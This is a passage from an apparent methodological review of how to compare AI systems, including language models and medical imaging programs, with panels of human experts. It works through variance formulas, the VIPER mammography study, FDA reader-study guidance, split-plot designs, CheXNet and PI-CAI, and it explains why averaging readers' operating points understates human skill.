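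The model works for any score, including the percentage of correct answers. The calculation is simpler if everyone answers the same *K* questions. Each person's difference on a question is their result (1 or 0) minus the model's. *S*² is the variance, across people, of each person's average difference. *Cov2* is the covariance between two people's differences across the questions, averaged over all pairs of people and divided by *K*. For percentages, this gives exactly the same result as the jackknife.

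Take the five experts from the beginning, who scored 60, 70, 75, 82 and 88% on 100 questions, while the model scored 80%. The variance of their scores is 0.0117, so *S*²/*J* is 0.0023. *Cov2* depends on the individual answers. Suppose that results on the same question have a correlation of 0.3 between two experts and 0.2 between an expert and the model. *Cov2* is then about 0.0015 and the standard error of the 5-point gap is 6.2 points. The table shows 95% intervals for the model's lead, and what would happen if the scores were the same on 1,000 questions:

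| Questions | Experts fixed | Experts random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 to +13 points | −9 to +19 points |
| 1,000 | +2 to +8 points | −8 to +18 points |

With 1,000 questions, the model's lead is clearly significant if the experts are treated as fixed. If they are treated as random, the interval barely narrows, because the extra questions only reduce *Cov2*. The number of experts limits precision here, whereas the number of cases limited it in the mammogram study. An evaluator can use the formula to decide whether to pay for more experts or more questions.

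### Models that answer differently each time

A CAD program gives nearly the same output each time it processes the same mammogram. Chakraborty notes that the small inconsistencies matter far less than the differences between radiologists, so he ignores the inconsistencies. Ignoring such variation is less safe for language models, which usually generate words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

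In the human comparison, this noise ends up in *Cov2* because every person's gap uses the same model answers. The calculation above already includes it, provided the randomness is independent from question to question. Evaluators can reduce it by running the model several times and averaging its results on each question. Suppose the model in the example always gets some questions right, never gets others right, and gets the rest right only sometimes. If it is right 80% of the time and answers are marked 1 or 0, the variance across questions is 0.16. If 0.06 of this comes from randomness between runs, averaging ten runs cuts that part to 0.006, and the standard error with 100 questions and random experts falls from 6.2 to 5.7 points.

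The other 0.10 reflects which questions the model tends to get right, so more runs cannot remove it. Treating ten runs on 100 questions as 1,000 independent answers would therefore make the error bar far too small. Miller recommends averaging repeated answers but advises against lowering the model's randomness setting just to get a steadier score.

When questions come in groups, such as several about the same text, the jackknife should leave out a whole group at a time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests models with several paraphrases of each question and likewise resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

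### What error bars on language models leave out

AI evaluations often omit or miscalculate even the basic uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. According to *evalci*, the field has largely reported scores without error bars. Where error bars are reported, they may be too small. Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that typical evaluation software underestimates standard errors by 40 to 60%, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

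The better current methods were designed to compare models with each other. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) builds on the paired standard error that Miller proposed. This is calculated by finding the difference between two models on each question, dividing the variance of these differences by the number of questions, and taking the square root. The method uses the statistical model from the mammogram study with a single, fixed reader. It suits a comparison of two particular models because the results don't need to generalise to a population of similar models.

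If an evaluator replaces one of the models with the average score of a human panel, the formula still works, but it treats the panel as fixed, so the result is the one in the middle column of the table above. To support a claim about experts in general, the evaluator has to add the term for differences between readers, which requires each reader's score, not just the average.

### Free software

Several free packages do these calculations. The R package RJafroc, described in *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Observer Performance*, includes Chakraborty's method for comparing one AI system with a group of radiologists on the same cases. *Comparing human and AI performance in medical machine learning* (McKinney, 2022) presents a Python library from Google that makes the same kind of comparison and can also test whether an algorithm is at most a set margin worse than the panel. *MRMCaov for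 R User Guide* (Smith and Hillis, 2025) describes an R package that compares diagnostic tests used by several readers on the same cases.

FDA's *iMRMC* is the most useful when not everyone has judged every case, which is common in AI evaluation. It also accepts yes-or-no answers. With small datasets, its estimate of the variance can be negative, an impossible value that usually means there are too few data to estimate the variance at all.

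## How many readers and cases: the VIPER study and the FDA's rules

Researchers can use the variances that measure a finished study's uncertainty to decide how many readers and cases the next study needs. FDA used such variances to plan VIPER (Validation of Imaging Premarket Evaluation and Regulation), which tested whether small laboratory studies can substitute for large clinical trials.

The trial VIPER used for comparison, DMIST, enrolled 49,528 women to compare digital mammograms with the older film kind. It had to be that large because few women who attend screening have cancer. Most manufacturers can't afford such a trial, so they show radiologists a few hundred mammograms in a laboratory, with a much higher share of cancers than a clinic would see. In AI benchmarks, people also answer selected questions away from their normal work, where no patient or client depends on the answer.

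VIPER reused images from the trial, as Gallas, Chen and colleagues describe in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*. All the images came from women with dense breasts, for whom the trial had found digital images clearly better. The researchers ran five reader studies with 20 radiologists in each. Recruitment was difficult, so many radiologists joined more than one study, reading different women's images each time, and 43 radiologists filled the 100 places.

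Each study had a split-plot design with four groups of radiologists. Every group read its own block of cases, once on film and once in digital form. The five studies used images from 716 women and produced 20,382 readings, according to *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022).

For each mammogram, the radiologist first decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, then rated how suspicious the image was on one of two 101-point scales, one for recall and one for no recall. The rating therefore could not contradict the decision, and the same readings were used to calculate sensitivity, specificity and the AUC.

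### What happens when half the patients are sick

The five studies differed in prevalence, the share of cases with cancer. They also differed in which healthy women they included. In the three "screening" studies, most healthy women had mammograms that had looked normal in the trial. In the two "challenge" studies, nearly all had mammograms that the trial's radiologists had wanted to follow up. Each cell gives the result for digital images first and film second:

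| Study | Prevalence | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIST trial, dense breasts | 0.8% | 0.78 / 0.68 | 57% / 44% | 91% / 90% |
| Screening, low | 11% | 0.70 / 0.73 | 68% / 69% | 61% / 59% |
| Screening, medium | 27% | 0.72 / 0.73 | 72% / 73% | 59% / 57% |
| Screening, high | 46% | 0.71 / 0.74 | 75% / 77% | 53% / 55% |
| Challenge, medium | 26% | 0.65 / 0.68 | 71% / 75% | 41% / 41% |
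| Challenge, high | 45% | 0.63 / 0.68 | 75% / 79% | 36% / 36% |

Across the three screening studies, the AUC changed by at most 0.02. As cancers became more common, sensitivity rose by 7 or 8 points and specificity fell by 4 to 8. The researchers had described the mix of cases to the radiologists, who apparently lowered their thresholds when they expected more cancers. This is sensible because a doubtful spot is more likely to be cancer when half the patients have it.

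The shift is only about twice the standard error of each figure, and Gallas and colleagues say that a joint analysis of the five studies should examine it further. The difference from the trial is much larger, but prevalence is only one possible cause. The laboratory radiologists also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and their decisions did not affect any patient. An experiment by Evans and colleagues, which Gallas and colleagues cite, better isolates the effect of prevalence because it used the same cases in two settings. Radiologists called more of these cases cancer in a set with 50% prevalence than when the researchers mixed them into ordinary screening work.

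The AUC depends on the choice of cases. For digital images, it fell from 0.72 to 0.65 when the healthy women became harder to tell from the sick ones, although prevalence hardly changed. An older experiment by Egglin and Feinstein on blood clots in the lungs did find a different AUC at 20% prevalence than at 60%.

A benchmark that asks whether a piece of code contains a security flaw has the same problem if half its samples contain one. Experts who notice this will say "yes" more readily than at work, so their sensitivity and specificity on the benchmark will not describe their everyday performance. Even if their behaviour stays the same, the share of their "yes" answers that are correct depends on how common flaws are. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 60%, 64% of "yes" answers are correct when half the samples contain a flaw, but only 1.4% are correct when 0.8% of samples do.

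VIPER did not reproduce the trial's advantage for digital images. Film scored slightly higher in all five studies, though never significantly by VIPER's standard. The highest upper limit of the five confidence intervals was 0.043, below the trial's difference of about 0.10 in favour of digital images, so small sample size alone does not explain the discrepancy. Gallas and colleagues point to the trial's different statistical analysis, and to VIPER's uncalibrated monitors and lack of the trial's original image-processing software. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a laboratory study can replace a trial, but it shows that viewing conditions may matter as much as sample size. Benchmark reports seldom describe viewing conditions. In the audit by Kang and colleagues, only one of the 49 image benchmarks with a human baseline gave the screen resolution.

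### More readers or more cases

How many experts a baseline needs depends on where the uncertainty comes from. In the dataset with nine radiologists and a detection program, the true differences between readers have a variance of about 0.0004, which stays the same however many mammograms they read. The errors that come from the cases shrink in proportion to the number of cases. The standard error of the AUC gap between radiologists and program is then:

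| Radiologists | 200 mammograms | 800 mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Unlimited | 0.030 | 0.015 |

Three radiologists with 800 mammograms give a more precise answer than any number of radiologists with 200.

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant difference if the true difference has a given size. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 to reach it in four out of five repetitions. Nine radiologists can therefore detect a gap of 0.09 with 80% power if they read 200 mammograms, and a gap of 0.05 if they read 800. They would need about 2,300 mammograms to detect the gap of 0.032 that the study measured. Three radiologists could not detect that gap with any number of mammograms, because the differences between the radiologists alone would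 make the standard error too large.

The imaginary benchmark from earlier, on which five experts scored between 60 and 88% and the model 80%, has the opposite problem. With the same assumptions about how answers correlate, the standard error of the model's lead, in percentage points, is:

| Experts | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 3.8 | 1.2 |

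Recruiting 15 more experts is better here than writing 900 more questions. It also requires fewer answers, since 20 experts answering 100 questions each give 2,000 answers, while five experts answering 1,000 each give 5,000.

The squared standard error has two parts, *S*²/*J* for the readers and *Cov2* for the cases. Adding readers helps most when *S*²/*J* is larger, and adding cases helps most when *Cov2* is larger.

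Reader studies in radiology are usually small. The systematic review *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* found a median of six readers, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. If a study has fewer than four, they advise treating the readers as fixed and limiting the conclusions to them.

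### From a pilot study to a sample size

Hillis and Schartz's free program automates this planning. The researcher enters variances from a pilot study or a similar earlier one, and the program rescales the parts that depend on the number of cases. If the pilot had *K*₀ cases and the new study will have *K*, the calculation for readers against a single machine is

squared standard error = [σ² + (*K*₀/*K*) × (*Var* + (*J* − 1) × *Cov2*)] / *J*.

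This formula produced the mammogram table above. The program itself handles comparisons of two kinds of scan read by the same doctors, which involve two more covariances. It lists the combinations of readers and cases that reach the desired power, allowing for the extra uncertainty from estimating a variance with few readers.

Their MRI example uses a pilot study of 114 patients to plan a study that could detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80% power. Three readers would not be enough, even with 2,000 patients. Five readers would need 213 patients, six would need 170 and eight would need 134. The last three designs require almost the same number of readings, so the choice depends on whether patients or radiologists are easier to find.

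The researcher also has to choose what size of difference the study should be able to detect. Hillis and Schartz recommend the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Using a pilot study's estimate instead is risky, because the new study will be too small if the true difference is smaller than that estimate but still important. The result could then be inconclusive, with no significant difference and a confidence interval that includes both trivial and important differences.

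Good variance estimates are hard to find because researchers rarely publish them. Benchmark developers could help by releasing every person's result on every question, so that others can calculate all the variance terms. *Standalone CAD* warns that Kooi and colleagues' method of entering a program's ratings several times gives the wrong variances for planning.

 

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* describes the plan for the FRACT-AI study, in which 18 clinicians look for fractures in 500 X-rays with and without AI help. This design gives 85% power to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy. The power calculation used variances from an earlier study of collapsed lungs, so the true power depends on whether clinicians vary as much when they look for fractures.

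*Artificial Intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* plans for 30 readers and at least 135 head scans, 82 of them with critical findings. It aims for 80% power to detect a 0.05 difference in AUC, assuming that readers have an average AUC of 0.75 and that the correlation between them is 0.35.

These numbers do not carry over to a comparison between people and a program. Given the variances in the mammogram dataset, 30 readers and 135 cases could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.10 or more between the readers and the program. A clinician who reads the same scan with and without help tends to find it easy or hard both times, so much of the random variation from the choice of cases cancels out. Less of that variation cancels out between a program and a clinician, because they often make errors on different scans.

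### Splitting the cases among the readers

When nine people read the same mammogram, the ninth reading adds little information because the first eight already show how hard the case is. A split-plot design assigns those later readings to new cases instead.

Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018), in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*, proved that this gives a more precise result for the same number of readers and readings. The argument is short in the notation used here. Divide *J* readers into *G* equal groups, and give each group its own block of cases, as large as the set that everyone would otherwise have shared. Each group's average gap has a squared standard error of *S*²/(*J*/*G*) + *Cov2*. The groups have different readers and different cases, so their errors are independent, and averaging *G* of them divides the squared error by *G*:

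squared standard error = *S*²/*J* + *Cov2*/*G*.

The readers' part is the same as before, but the cases' part is *G* times smaller. For nine radiologists and a program that processes every mammogram, the options look like this:

| Design | Mammograms | Readings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine read the same 200 | 200 | 1,800 | 0.032 |
| Three groups read 200 each | 600 | 1,800 | 0.020 |
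| All nine read all 600 | 600 | 5,400 | 0.019 |
| Three groups divide 200 among them | 200 | 600 | 0.034 |

The second design is almost as precise as the third with a third of the readings, but it needs 400 more mammograms with a known diagnosis. If those are unavailable, a fully crossed design gives the most precise result, though the last row shows that it is only slightly better than splitting the 200 cases, which saves two thirds of the work.

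VIPER's figures show both effects. Gallas compares VIPER's low-prevalence study, which used a split-plot design, with a fully crossed alternative that also has 20 readers. The split-plot design lowered the standard error of the AUC from 0.041 to 0.023, mainly because it could include 80 cancers instead of 30. Both designs had 308 healthy women. The split-plot design halved the number of readings of their mammograms, but this raised the standard error of specificity only from 0.039 to 0.040.

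Gallas's rules of thumb limit how far a study can be split. The rules are at least three readers per case, to measure how much readers differ, and at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases per reader, to estimate each reader's accuracy. Gallas and colleagues also recommend giving every reader a similar number of cases.

Split-plot designs suit AI benchmarks particularly well because a benchmark often has far more questions with known answers than its experts have time for. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) shows how full crossing can limit the number of participants. Each participant had to rate ten models' answers to 62 questions, 620 answers in all, and the researchers could get no more than 47 people under that requirement. If each person had rated the answers to half the questions, the load would have been 310 answers.

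### FDA's rules for running the study

A large sample makes a result more precise but does not remove bias. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives manufacturers of computer-aided detection programs non-binding advice on avoiding bias, and recommends that they provide evidence that doctors read better with the programs than without. Such programs usually reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers still use this route for newer kinds of AI. For example, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports the clearance of a detection program built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model.

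| Recommendation | What it prevents | In an AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the measures and analysis in advance | Reporting whichever result looks best | Applies unchanged |
| Choose readers who represent the intended users | Selection bias: a panel from one clinic may not be typical | Applies to the experts the claim is about |
| Randomize readers, cases and reading conditions | Practice or fatigue favouring one condition | Shuffle the questions for each person |
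| Leave at least four weeks between readings of the same case | Readers remembering their first answer | Needed only if people answer a question twice |
| Limit the reuse of test cases | Tuning the program to the test | Applies, and is harder to enforce |
| Keep the people who set the answers out of the reader panel | Readers agreeing with their own mistakes | Question writers and checkers should not be test-takers |

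Under the first rule, FDA wants the protocol to state not only the measure but also what result would count as success, how the researchers will score answers, why they chose these numbers of readers and cases, and what they will do if a statistical assumption fails. AI researchers have begun to ask for similar things. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting framework, asks evaluators to justify their sample size, state the smallest difference they could detect and say which analyses they planned in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that researchers should register in advance their reasons for excluding participants and use blinded review for violations. Otherwise, they could see an expert's low score and then exclude that expert as "not serious".

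The four-week gap matters for studies that test the same people with and without AI help. VIPER's shortest gap was 27 days and its median was about seven weeks. Radiologists also read half the cases on film and half in digital form in the first session, then swapped, so that neither format always came second. A baseline in which each person answers every question once needs no gap. Neither does a language model that starts each question afresh, because it keeps no memory of its previous attempt. It may have learned the answers in training, but a gap would not fix that.

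This makes the reuse rule the most important one for AI benchmarks. The FDA worries that developers who repeatedly test a program on the same scans will gradually fit it to them, even unintentionally. Manufacturers who want to reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each one appears, log every access and recruit new readers for each study. Developers should see only summary results. If a test mixes old and new cases, the manufacturer should also report the results for each group separately, since a higher score on the old cases suggests that the program has been fitted to them. A public benchmark breaks most of these rules, but its owners can keep some questions private and compare scores on the public and private questions.

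The FDA allows manufacturers to add sick patients and difficult cases so that a study can be smaller, but it advises against choosing cases by how the program performed on them. Dropping every question that current models can answer from a benchmark creates a similar bias, because it makes those models look worse relative to people.

AI evaluators have to decide what to tell readers about prevalence, the share of cases in the test that are positive. VIPER's radiologists knew roughly what it was, whereas *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists keeping readers unaware of it as good practice. Readers who aren't told may start with the rate they see at work and adjust as they go, which makes their thresholds depend on the order of the cases. Telling them makes their thresholds steadier but fits them to the test's prevalence. Either choice can work if the readers and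 the model get the same information and the report states what it was. Collecting a rating as well as a yes-or-no answer, as VIPER did, lets the analyst separate a difference in skill from a difference in threshold.

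## The average expert: CheXNet and other early deep-learning comparisons

In many comparisons of AI with doctors, each doctor answers only yes or no, using their own threshold. The researchers then have to combine these answers into a single figure for the "average doctor", and the simplest way makes doctors look less skilled than they are.

One of the best-known comparisons of this kind involved CheXNet, a neural network from Stanford University that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues developed it with a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, which software had labelled by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases (*CheXNet*, 2017). For the human comparison, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 of the X-rays. Like the program, they saw only a frontal image and no medical history.

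The radiologists' labels also served as the reference standard, because no laboratory test or CT scan had settled who had pneumonia. In an early version of the paper, the researchers scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and the model against the majority vote of each group of three in turn. All four radiologists' points lay below the model's ROC curve. Stanford Medicine announced in a news release, *algorithm can diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists* (2017), that the algorithm had outperformed each of the four.

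The final version, from December 2017, used the F1 score instead:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of pneumonias a rater finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed pneumonias. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. The score does not count patients correctly called healthy.

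Rajpurkar and colleagues counted the model as a fifth rater, compared each rater's labels with those of the other four, and averaged the four F1 scores. The model scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. One radiologist scored 0.442, so the model no longer beat all four. The paper gives the gap between the model and the radiologists' average as 0.051, slightly more than the difference between 0.435 and 0.387, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.084.

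These scores measure agreement, not correctness. The F1 score between two raters is the same whichever one is treated as correct, so three quarters of each radiologist's score reflects agreement with other radiologists and one quarter reflects agreement with the model. The averages imply a typical F1 score of about 0.37 between two radiologists, which means they agreed with the model somewhat more than with each other. This may be because the model had learned from many radiologists' reports and gave a typical opinion, without any one person's quirks. The study could not test whether that opinion was right.

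The interval is also too narrow for a claim about radiologists in general, because the researchers resampled the images but kept the same four radiologists. The spread among the four scores gives their average a standard error of about 0.02, roughly the same as the standard error the interval implies for the sampling of images. Part of that spread also comes from which images were sampled, so we can't simply add the two. But the interval's lower limit is only 0.005, so a little extra uncertainty would make the gap non-significant.

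### Why the average reader falls below the curve

Suppose two readers are equally skilled. Each reader's suspicion ratings for healthy and sick patients follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart, which gives both readers an AUC of 0.92. One reader has a low threshold for calling a patient sick and the other has a high one. A machine's curves have centres 1.8 standard deviations apart, so its AUC is slightly lower, at 0.90.

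| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with the low threshold | 31% | 93% |
| Reader with the high threshold | 7% | 69% |
| Average of the two | 19% | 81% |
| Machine | 19% | 82% |
| Either reader, with a threshold in between | 19% | 87% |

The average lies on a straight line between the two readers' points, and the ROC curve bulges above that line. Averaging therefore understates the readers' sensitivity by 6 points, and the weaker machine seems to beat them. The error grows with the distance between the thresholds and disappears if equally skilled readers all use the same threshold. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, point out that a model can lie above the average human point even when, at every threshold, some human outperforms it.

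Averaging F1 scores has a similar problem. Suppose 60 of 420 patients have pneumonia, roughly the proportion in the CheXNet test. The reader with the low threshold finds 56 cases and raises 111 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.49. The other finds 41 cases and raises 24 false alarms, for a score of 0.66. Their average is 0.58, while the machine reaches 0.61 at its best threshold. A doctor who doesn't know the scoring rule or the share of sick patients can't look for the best threshold the way a developer can.

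The same thing can happen on a benchmark with yes-or-no answers. If half the items are positive, each reader gets 81.2% right and the machine gets up to 81.6%. With a threshold midway between their two, each reader would have scored 84.1%.

The average has one practical use, which is to predict results when each patient sees one of the two readers at random. In that case, 81% of sick patients and 19% of healthy ones will get a positive reading. A machine with the same false-positive rate would find slightly more of the sick, which a hospital would want to know. But this doesn't mean the machine is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, and the hospital would gain more by getting its doctors to agree on a threshold.

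### Treating readers as studies

When medical researchers combine several studies of one diagnostic test, each study has its own sensitivity and specificity, partly because the thresholds differ. Statisticians therefore fit a "summary ROC curve" through the studies' results. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) proposes doing the same for doctors by treating each reader as a separate study.

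The analyst first counts each reader's true and false positives and negatives. Software then fits a curve through the readers' points, using a random-effects model that allows readers to differ in skill as well as threshold. The area under this curve serves as the average reader's AUC. The particular model that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used assumes that

sensitivity = (false-positive rate)^θ,

which gives an AUC of 1/(1 + θ). Guessing corresponds to a θ of 1, and a smaller θ means greater skill.

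They applied the method to five prominent studies and compared the resulting AUC with the model's in three: CheXNet, Esteva and colleagues' study of skin cancer, and Bien and colleagues' study of abnormalities on knee MRI scans.

| Study | Readers | Model's AUC | Readers' AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| CheXNet | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |
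| Knee MRI | Radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons | 0.94 | 0.95 (0.94 to 0.97) |

Averaging mattered most in the skin-cancer study, where dermatologists decided whether a lesion needed a biopsy. The original figure showed the average dermatologist below the model's curve, but only four of the 22 dermatologists did worse than that average. The summary curve instead puts the dermatologists ahead of the model.

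In CheXNet, averaging made little difference because the average point was already close to the summary curve. The reanalysis mainly shows that four readers and about 60 pneumonia cases are too few for a precise estimate of radiologists' performance. In the blog version of *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner notes that at the average radiologist's false-positive rate, plausible sensitivities range from about 0.3 to 0.7. The model's AUC of 0.77 also seems to come from a different test set, since the final version of the CheXNet paper reports 0.768 on a larger set of images with software-generated labels. The earlier version reports an AUC of 0.788 on the 420 images that the radiologists read. Both figures are well inside the radiologists' interval, so the data don't establish whether the model or the radiologists performed better.

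The knee study found no significant difference between doctors and the model, and the reanalysis gave the same result. The other two reanalyses show that the method is flexible. In a breast-screening study by McKinney and colleagues, each radiologist read a different set of mammograms, and the average point fell below the 95% interval for the summary curve. Tschandl and colleagues had 301 people classify 28 skin lesions each. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer drew a separate curve for each level of experience, and the average points were again well below the curves.

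### How far to trust the summary curves

For most of the studies, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had no raw data, so they estimated each reader's position by eye from the published figures. Errors in these estimates probably do not explain the skin-cancer result. For a reader with a false-positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 93%, misreading the sensitivity by two percentage points would change the AUC by only about 0.01, and random errors would partly cancel across 22 readers.

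The assumed shape of the curve is a bigger concern. The two imaginary readers above both have a true AUC of 0.92, but fitting the formula to each one separately gives 0.94 for the reader with the low threshold and 0.88 for the reader with the high threshold. Averaging their θ values gives 0.91, which is close to the true value because the two errors nearly cancel. They would not cancel if every reader had a high threshold.

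Most of the curve is also extrapolated, because the two readers have false-positive rates of 7% and 31%, and over three quarters of the horizontal axis lies outside that range. The machine's curve comes from its actual ratings at every threshold. A gap of 0.03 between an extrapolated area and a measured one, as in the skin-cancer study, is suggestive at best.

Sparse data make the problem worse. A sample of four readers gives little information about how much radiologists differ. With only 28 images per reader, many readers' points are also imprecise. If half the images showed cancer, the sensitivity estimate for a reader with a true sensitivity of 80% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

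The method also assumes that each reader saw different patients, as separate studies would. Most reader studies use one set of cases for everyone, which Oakden-Rayner acknowledges makes the variation between cases look too small. For the nine radiologists compared with the mammogram program, the spread of their AUCs gives their average a standard error of 0.010, but including the sampling error they shared by reading the same mammograms raises it to 0.021. The dermatologists' interval of 0.96 to 0.98 is probably too narrow for the same reason, and so is the already wide one for CheXNet.

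Oakden-Rayner also mentions simulations in which summary curves still underestimated performance. Even so, he prefers summary curves to asking doctors for graded ratings, the usual basis for MRMC analysis, because outside mammography most doctors never give such ratings in practice. He cites research in which doctors who had to give them mostly chose values near the ends of the scale.

### Matching each reader's threshold

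A simpler solution is to set the machine's threshold so that its specificity equals a particular reader's, then compare only their sensitivities. This requires no ratings from the doctors and no assumption about the shape of their curve.

| Reader | False-positive rate of both | Reader's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 31% | 93% | 90% |
| High threshold | 7% | 69% | 62% |

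The machine's sensitivity is now lower than both readers', by 5 points on average. The machine's specificity has to be matched to each reader's separately. Matching it to the readers' average specificity would bring back the original error, with a sensitivity of 82% for the machine and an average of 81% for the readers.

The individual gaps can go into the same formula as the AUC gaps between radiologists and the mammogram program, which treats both readers and cases as random. The jackknife should reset the machine's threshold each time it leaves out a case, because the match depends on the sample. A system in use needs a threshold fixed in advance, and matching after the fact does not test whether the developers chose a good one.

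Merry and colleagues consider matching to be the best common approach, but object that researchers usually compare at only one or two points, such as 90% sensitivity. They prefer a table showing which person or model would do the least harm for each combination of disease prevalence and relative harm of the two kinds of error. Their example compares two models with 15 specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease. If 17.7% of people have the disease and both errors are equally harmful, one of the models is the best choice. Among the patients that model flags, 41% have the disease, and if a false alarm is five times as harmful as a miss in this group, one of the specialists is best.

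Such a table makes the value judgement explicit, but it doesn't account for sampling error, as Merry and colleagues acknowledge. The specialist who scores best out of 15 on one set of images probably ranks first partly by luck, and few patients could see that specialist anyway.

### Four experts and a claim of superiority

Small human panels were normal in this period. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 non-randomised studies published up to June 2019 that compared deep learning with doctors on medical images. The median study had five clinicians, four of them experts, and a test set of 337 images. Only 14 of the 81 reported how they chose their sample size. According to Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, who cite this review, at least 70% of the studies averaged sensitivity or specificity separately or used measures derived from such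 averages.

The claims were seldom modest. Of the 77 abstracts that commented on the comparison, these are the verdicts:

| Verdict on the AI | Abstracts |
|---|---|
| Superior to clinicians | 23 |
| Comparable or better | 13 |
| Comparable | 25 |
| Able to help clinicians do better | 14 |
| Not superior | 2 |

None of the 23 abstracts that reported superiority stated that prospective trials, which test a system on new patients, were still needed. Seven papers suggested that doctors could already use the algorithm, but only two had tested it prospectively in a real clinical setting. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, most often because of their analysis.

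Calling a system "comparable" to experts can be as hard to justify as calling it "superior", because showing that it is no worse requires a margin fixed in advance, not just a non-significant difference.

Recent reviews are mixed on whether practice has improved. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer models, found an average of 12 clinicians per model (range 1 to 109). This is higher than the earlier median of four experts, but it may not show progress, because a few large panels can raise an average without changing the typical study, and the 12 include clinicians of all levels.

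Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reviewed 21 studies published since 2019. One was a randomised trial, and only two of the other 20 were prospective, compared with nine of 81 in the earlier review. The comparison is rough, because the newer review is small and used a different search method, but it gives no sign of a major change. The reviewers rated only three studies as having a low risk of bias.

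Some of the results most favourable to AI working alone came from studies with specially selected cases or very few sick patients. In one lung-cancer test with ten cancers, the AI found nine and the radiologists found six. This 30-percentage-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), and the AI raised false alarms in 3.1% of healthy people, compared with 0.3% for the radiologists. In another study, the radiologists being evaluated also provided the reference standard, much as in CheXNet.

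The clearest improvement is in breast screening, where researchers have moved from small laboratory tests to everyday practice. The review *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Detecting Lung Nodules* (Khalid, Khaliq and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 80,033 women and a German study with 463,094. Both compared radiologists using AI support with the usual two radiologists, so neither shows how AI alone compares with a radiologist alone. A third study, with 55,581 women, also evaluated AI alone and found it no worse than two radiologists by the study's criterion. But the same review includes a 2022 lung study with 143 participants whose human baseline was a single radiologist.

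## Which human to compare with: the PI-CAI prostate MRI study

Whether an AI system matches doctors depends on which doctors it is compared with and how they work. PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI), a study of cancer detection on prostate MRI scans, compared one AI system with a panel of radiologists who read scans for the study and with the readings doctors had made when the patients originally came for diagnosis. The AI beat the panel but only matched the original readings.

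Earlier comparisons of AI with radiologists on prostate MRI had mostly used small groups of patients from single hospitals, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Radiologists for the Initial Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer*. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) collected 10,207 scans from the Netherlands and Norway and kept 1,000 for the final test. The AI came from an open competition in which developers submitted 293 algorithms, according to *PI-CAI Challenge*, a discussion of the paper by two urologists, Sayyid and Klaassen (2024). The PI-CAI researchers retrained the best five algorithms on the remaining scans and combined them with equal weight.

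The task was to find clinically significant cancer, defined as a tumour of grade 2 or higher on pathologists' five-grade scale. Tissue samples showed which men had such a tumour. The researchers required at least three years of follow-up to confirm that the other men did not.

According to PI-CAI's *Reader Study* page, the panel had 62 radiologists from 45 centres in 20 countries, with 1 to 23 years of experience. They joined through referrals, conference talks and an open call, so they were not a random sample. About three quarters counted as experts, meaning they had read more than 1,000 prostate scans in total and read more than 200 a year. Together, the panel read 400 of the 1,000 test scans in a split-plot design, with each radiologist assigned one of four blocks of 100. For each man, they gave a suspicion rating from 0 to 100 and scored suspicious spots on PI-RADS, a standard five-point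 scale on which 3 or more usually leads to a biopsy.

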